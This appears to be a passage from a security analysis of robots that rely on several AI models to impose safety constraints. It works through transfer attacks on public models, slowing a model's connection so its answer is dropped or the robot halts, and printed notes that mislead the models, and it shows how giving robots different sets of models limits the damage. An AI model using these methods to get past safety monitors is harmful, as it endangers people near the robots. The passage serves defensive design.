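Knowing a second model helps the attacker most when its parameters are public. The attack program must then also run that model at every step, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the models' combined size. At M-Attack-V2's fastest setting, another model of similar size would add only seconds per image.

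The robot's delay depends partly on the rule. If all the models run at the same time, the any-source rule lets the robot impose a constraint as soon as one model reports it, but the robot can't conclude that no constraint is needed until every model has answered. If each of five models independently misses the deadline in 5% of queries, at least one is late about 23% of the time. By slowing a model's connection, an attacker could remove that source if late answers count as "no constraint", or stop the robot if they count as a danger.

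The effort needed to devise an attack can also differ from the effort needed to repeat it, and the smartcard scale that GlobalPlatform describes scores the two separately. Secret knowledge of the target counts for up to 9 points when an attacker devises the attack, but only up to 5 when someone repeats it. This difference matters to a manufacturer that sells thousands of identical robots, because one person can buy a robot, find a note that misleads all its models and publish it for others to print.

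Giving robots different sets of models would make such a note less useful to an attacker. Suppose the manufacturer has six models and gives each robot three of them, and a note misleads four of the six. Only 4 of the 20 possible groups of three consist entirely of misled models, so the note would remove the constraint on a fifth of the robots. If each robot instead picked three models at random for every task, the note would eventually work on all of them, and each robot would have an 89% chance of losing the constraint at least once in ten tasks.
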